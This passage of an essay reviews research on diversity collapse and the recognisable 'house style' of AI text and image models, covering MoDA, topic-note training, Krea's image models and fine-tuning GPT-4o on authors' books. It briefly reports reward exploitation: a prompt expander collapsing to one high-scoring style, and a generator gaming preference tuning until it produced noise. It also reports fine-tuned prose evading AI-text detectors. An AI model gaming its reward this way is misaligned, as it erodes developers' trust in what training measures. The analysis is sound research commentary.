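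One prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You're king now." GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers, while a small Llama model trained with the new method wrote about bear princes and an underwater kingdom of the supernatural. The contrast is vivid, but it is weak evidence for the method because the two models differ in much more than their training objective.

### Forty shades of blue

A model that gives varied answers can be a nuisance to someone who wants one reliable answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method called MoDA that makes the variety optional. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, with a different instruction each time, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". Nobody specifies what the roles mean. A user who wants a single ordinary answer can leave out the role.

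The reward for answer *i* is roughly

$$r_i=\lambda_q\,q_i+\lambda_d\,g_i\,\min_{j\neq i}\frac{1-\mathrm{sim}(y_i,y_j)}{2}-\text{penalties}$$

Here *q* depends on a reward model's score, and the last fraction is the distance to the most similar of the other five answers. The gate *g* is 1 if the answer scores high enough compared with the original model's answers to the same prompt, and 0 otherwise, so a bad answer gets no reward for being different. The penalties discourage useless differences, such as switching to another language, which training could otherwise reward.

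*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) instead uses determinants to reward a whole group of answers for its variety. For two answers with similarity *s*, such a determinant is 1 − *s*², which is zero if they are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. *Forty Shades of Blue* objects that this method gives every answer in a group the same reward, even if only one of them added variety.

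When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the small model Qwen3-8B gave 18 different answers before the training and 40 after it. Without the diversity reward, the trained model was less varied than the untrained model with numbered roles. With only the diversity reward, variety was highest, but accuracy with roles fell sharply. These comparisons are good evidence that the reward controls variety, since the training algorithm stayed the same.

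The best scores deserve some suspicion, however. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, its variety on open-ended requests from the *Artificial Hivemind* collection rose from 0.136 to 0.909, so the average similarity of its answers fell to about 0.09. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.11 between answers to entirely different requests. They may have used a different embedding model, but answers to the same request shouldn't be that unrelated.

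The paper also uses the model's accuracy on general tests instead of rating the quality of those answers. On another collection of creative prompts, where quality was scored, the same model's score fell from 4.90 to 3.39 as its variety tripled.

### Keeping the choice of subject

Springer and colleagues located the loss more precisely by treating writing as two steps. A model chooses what to write about, *z*, and then puts it into words, *y*:

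$$P(y)=\sum_z R(z)\,Q(y\mid z)$$

Ordinary fine-tuning on examples teaches the model to answer helpfully, which changes *Q*, but also to choose from the narrow range of subjects in the examples, which changes *R*. The researchers wanted to change only *Q*.

In one attempt to restore variety, researchers put notes before each document in the pretraining data, such as "TOPIC: family relationships" and "ACTION: departure". They also added notes to the fine-tuning examples, but ignored the model's errors in predicting them. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to write an answer from given notes, without directly teaching it which notes to choose. In use, the model writes its own notes before the answer.

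At best, the method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a fine-tuned model and its base model. This result was for stories written by a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The fine-tuning did not use human preferences, so something else caused the loss of variety. The method's success suggests that much of the loss came from the model copying the choice of subjects in its fine-tuning examples.

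Under ordinary fine-tuning, more examples made the models' output less varied. More examples made it more varied when the models learned from thousands of people's survey answers, probably because those answers were themselves varied. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) also relies on varied data, training a base model on additional creative writing before reinforcement learning.

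Springer and colleagues' method may do less to change house style, because the fine-tuning examples determine *Q*, the way the model puts a subject into words. If those examples all share a voice, the model could write about a thousand different subjects in that voice, and experienced readers might recognise it as easily as before.

### What the usual scores miss

*Forty Shades of Blue* contains an unintended example of how outputs can differ by one measure and still share an obvious habit. The researchers asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The trained model's six roles named five other books as well:

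- *The Night Fire*
- *The Night Circus*
- *To Kill a Mockingbird*
- *The Night Tiger*
- *The Midnight Library*
- *The Great Gatsby*

These are six different books in several genres, and the list would score as a great improvement on an embedding measure. But four of the six have "night" in the title, which a person would notice at once.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), looked for habits of this kind in creative writing by examining the emotional arc (how feelings rise and fall over a text) and the type of opening. Both still varied little, even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. Earlier work had mostly judged such methods by the diversity of wording and embeddings, which can improve while the structure stays the same. For example, a story about a lighthouse and a story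 about a car park could both open with the weather and end in quiet hope.

The paper's preliminary explanation is that the preference data contain hidden signals favouring certain arcs and openings, which training exploits and amplifies. This is plausible because a diversity reward based on embeddings gives the model little reason to vary anything that embeddings barely register. The same could happen with any other measure. Springer and colleagues include narrative structure in their labels, but they average over eight features, so more varied locations could hide a lack of change in structure.

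These structural habits may matter more to readers than the ones the repairs fixed. A reader of one story about a king can't tell whether the model's next story would be about a bear prince, but may recognise the ending from dozens of earlier stories. The work on these repairs did not test whether readers still recognised the output as machine-made or found it eerie.

### Tuning pictures to one taste

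The image company Krea deliberately chose a style for FLUX.1 Krea, a model it made with Black Forest Labs. It wanted to avoid the "AI look". *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025), which quotes Krea's account of the model at length, describes this look as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur.

Krea blames part of the look on automatic aesthetic scores, which developers use to select training pictures. It found that a popular scorer, LAION Aesthetics, favoured bright images, soft textures, blurry backgrounds and pictures of women. Krea also blames the averaging of users' preferences. It argues that if one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a model trained on both sets of choices won't lean far enough toward either style to please anyone. This resembles the earlier example in which every group's second choice displaces all the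 favourites.

According to ScriptByAI's *Free AI Image Generator That Actually Makes Images Look Human*, Krea fine-tuned the model on fewer than a million chosen images. It then used preferences from its own labellers, who knew what look the company wanted, to deliberately narrow the output toward that look. If the result avoids the AI look, it does so with a narrower range of styles, so the AI look would come from the particular style other developers had converged on rather than from narrowness itself. People may also start to notice a new house style once they have seen enough of it.

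The evidence that Krea's model escapes the AI look is weak. The article's author compared three pairs of generated pictures and preferred Krea's, which is one person's opinion. BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, the release announcement from Black Forest Labs, says the model overcomes the AI look and matches the company's own FLUX1.1 [pro] in people's preferences. A tie suggests that removing the look didn't make people like the model less, but didn't make them like it much more either. The page also offers commercial licences, and both Black Forest Labs and Krea benefit if customers believe rival models look artificial.

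*Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes a "prompt expander" for Krea's next model. The expander is a language model that turns a short request into a detailed description for the image generator. The team trained it by reinforcement learning to produce better pictures, and found that an expander trained this way can settle on a single safe style that scores well. To prevent this, they added a reward for visual differences between pictures from the same prompt.

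Lee and colleagues also tried reducing that reward during training. Once its weight became too small, the pictures quickly became less varied, so they kept the reward throughout. This is close to a controlled experiment, since the other rewards presumably stayed the same. It suggests that the pressure toward one style is always present and takes effect as soon as nothing opposes it. But they tried this only briefly and give no figures.

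Their report also links training to artifacts. Rewards for beauty and for following the prompt led the generator to make pictures that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers or distorted text. General-purpose AI judges often missed these errors, so the developers trained another reward model to catch them. They also found that, in preference tuning, the generator could widen the gap in likelihood between chosen and rejected pictures by making both less likely. It then drifted from what it had learned in pretraining and eventually produced fine-grained visual noise.

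If that happens in other generators, two of the rival explanations overlap more than they seem to. People may react to small errors, as the error explanation holds, but the training objective may have caused those errors.

Lee and colleagues also removed all AI-made pictures from the pretraining data, because even a small share of them biased the output. They say synthetic pictures are easier to learn from, which limits how good the model can become. This is another observation from a developer without published measurements. Krea also promotes the model as "the most aesthetic open-source image model available", so outsiders would need to repeat these tests before anyone relies on them.

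### Training on one author's books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, provides the strongest evidence that training can remove the machine-made quality of prose. The earlier comparisons from this study used models that were only prompted, but the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

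The researchers cut each author's books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. They then trained the model to write each excerpt from its description, using the same loss as ordinary fine-tuning on examples. They left the original passages that the model would be tested on out of the training data.

In the test, people with MFA training and the models each wrote up to 450 words in an author's style. The human writers and the prompted models received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's voice and detailed instructions about the content. Readers then compared a human excerpt with an AI one without knowing which was which. This table gives the share who chose the AI excerpt:

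| Readers | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA-trained | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General | Better written | 57% | 70% |

The paper states the shares for the fine-tuned models. The others come from its odds ratios, which are easy to misread. They compare the odds of choosing the AI excerpt with the odds of choosing the human one. If *p* is the share who chose the AI excerpt, the ratio is

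$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

A share of 58% gives a ratio of about 1.9, which matches the reported 1.87. By the same calculation, the ratio of nearly eight to one in favour of human writing before fine-tuning means that MFA readers chose the human excerpt about 73% of the time. Ordinary odds of eight to one would mean 89%, so the experts disliked prompted AI prose less than it appears from the ratio.

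*Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper, reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62% afterwards. Three experts judged each pair. If each expert chose independently at the rates in the table, taking the majority vote for each pair would give almost exactly these figures. The two papers therefore probably describe the same judgements, counted differently.

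The experts only slightly preferred the fine-tuned prose, with a margin of error for quality from about 52% to 63%, but the change from 27% is large. The detector Pangram identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. For GPTZero, a second detector, the figures were 91% and 0%. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer accounted for a measurable part of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices.

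The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from GPT-4o alone and covered 30. Even so, further training of an already post-trained model removed most of what the detectors recognised, and typically cost $81 per author. The house style can't be an unavoidable result of predicting one token at a time, since the fine-tuned models also generate text that way.

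### What is left when experts prefer the machine

If experts who don't know the source prefer the AI's excerpt, it is hard to argue that machine prose must have a flaw careful readers can sense. But these readers only chose the better excerpt. They didn't rate how eerie either one was, so they could have preferred an excerpt and still found it strange.

The human excerpts were also imitations. The MFA writers worked from 20 samples, while each fine-tuned model was trained on all of an author's books. A novelist writing in their own voice might have done better. The instructions also specified the content in detail, so the models could not choose a stock character such as the lighthouse keeper.

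Each fine-tuned model also contributed only one excerpt. As with FLUX.1 Krea, the training replaced a general style with a particular one, and nobody measured whether that made the output more varied. Someone who read 50 excerpts from a model trained on one author might notice its habits, including some that the author doesn't have. The test was too short to reveal such habits, or problems with plot or consistency over a whole novel.

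Within those limits, other readers have reacted similarly. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* cites a blind quiz by the *New York Times* in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. It also cites a *New Yorker* report that accomplished novelists struggled to tell imitations by fine-tuned models from human writing.

All of these readers judged unlabeled text, so the results don't show whether they would still prefer the AI's prose if they knew its source. The experiments on labels suggest that many would like it a little less, no matter how good the imitation was.

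The companion paper's interviews with 21 of the writers show how expert readers reacted when they learned that AI had written the text they had just judged better. Some described something like shock, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. They could not point to anything in the text that explained their unease. It resembles the unease of the person in Mori's essay who shakes a lifelike hand and finds it cold, because it began only when they learned what they were dealing with.
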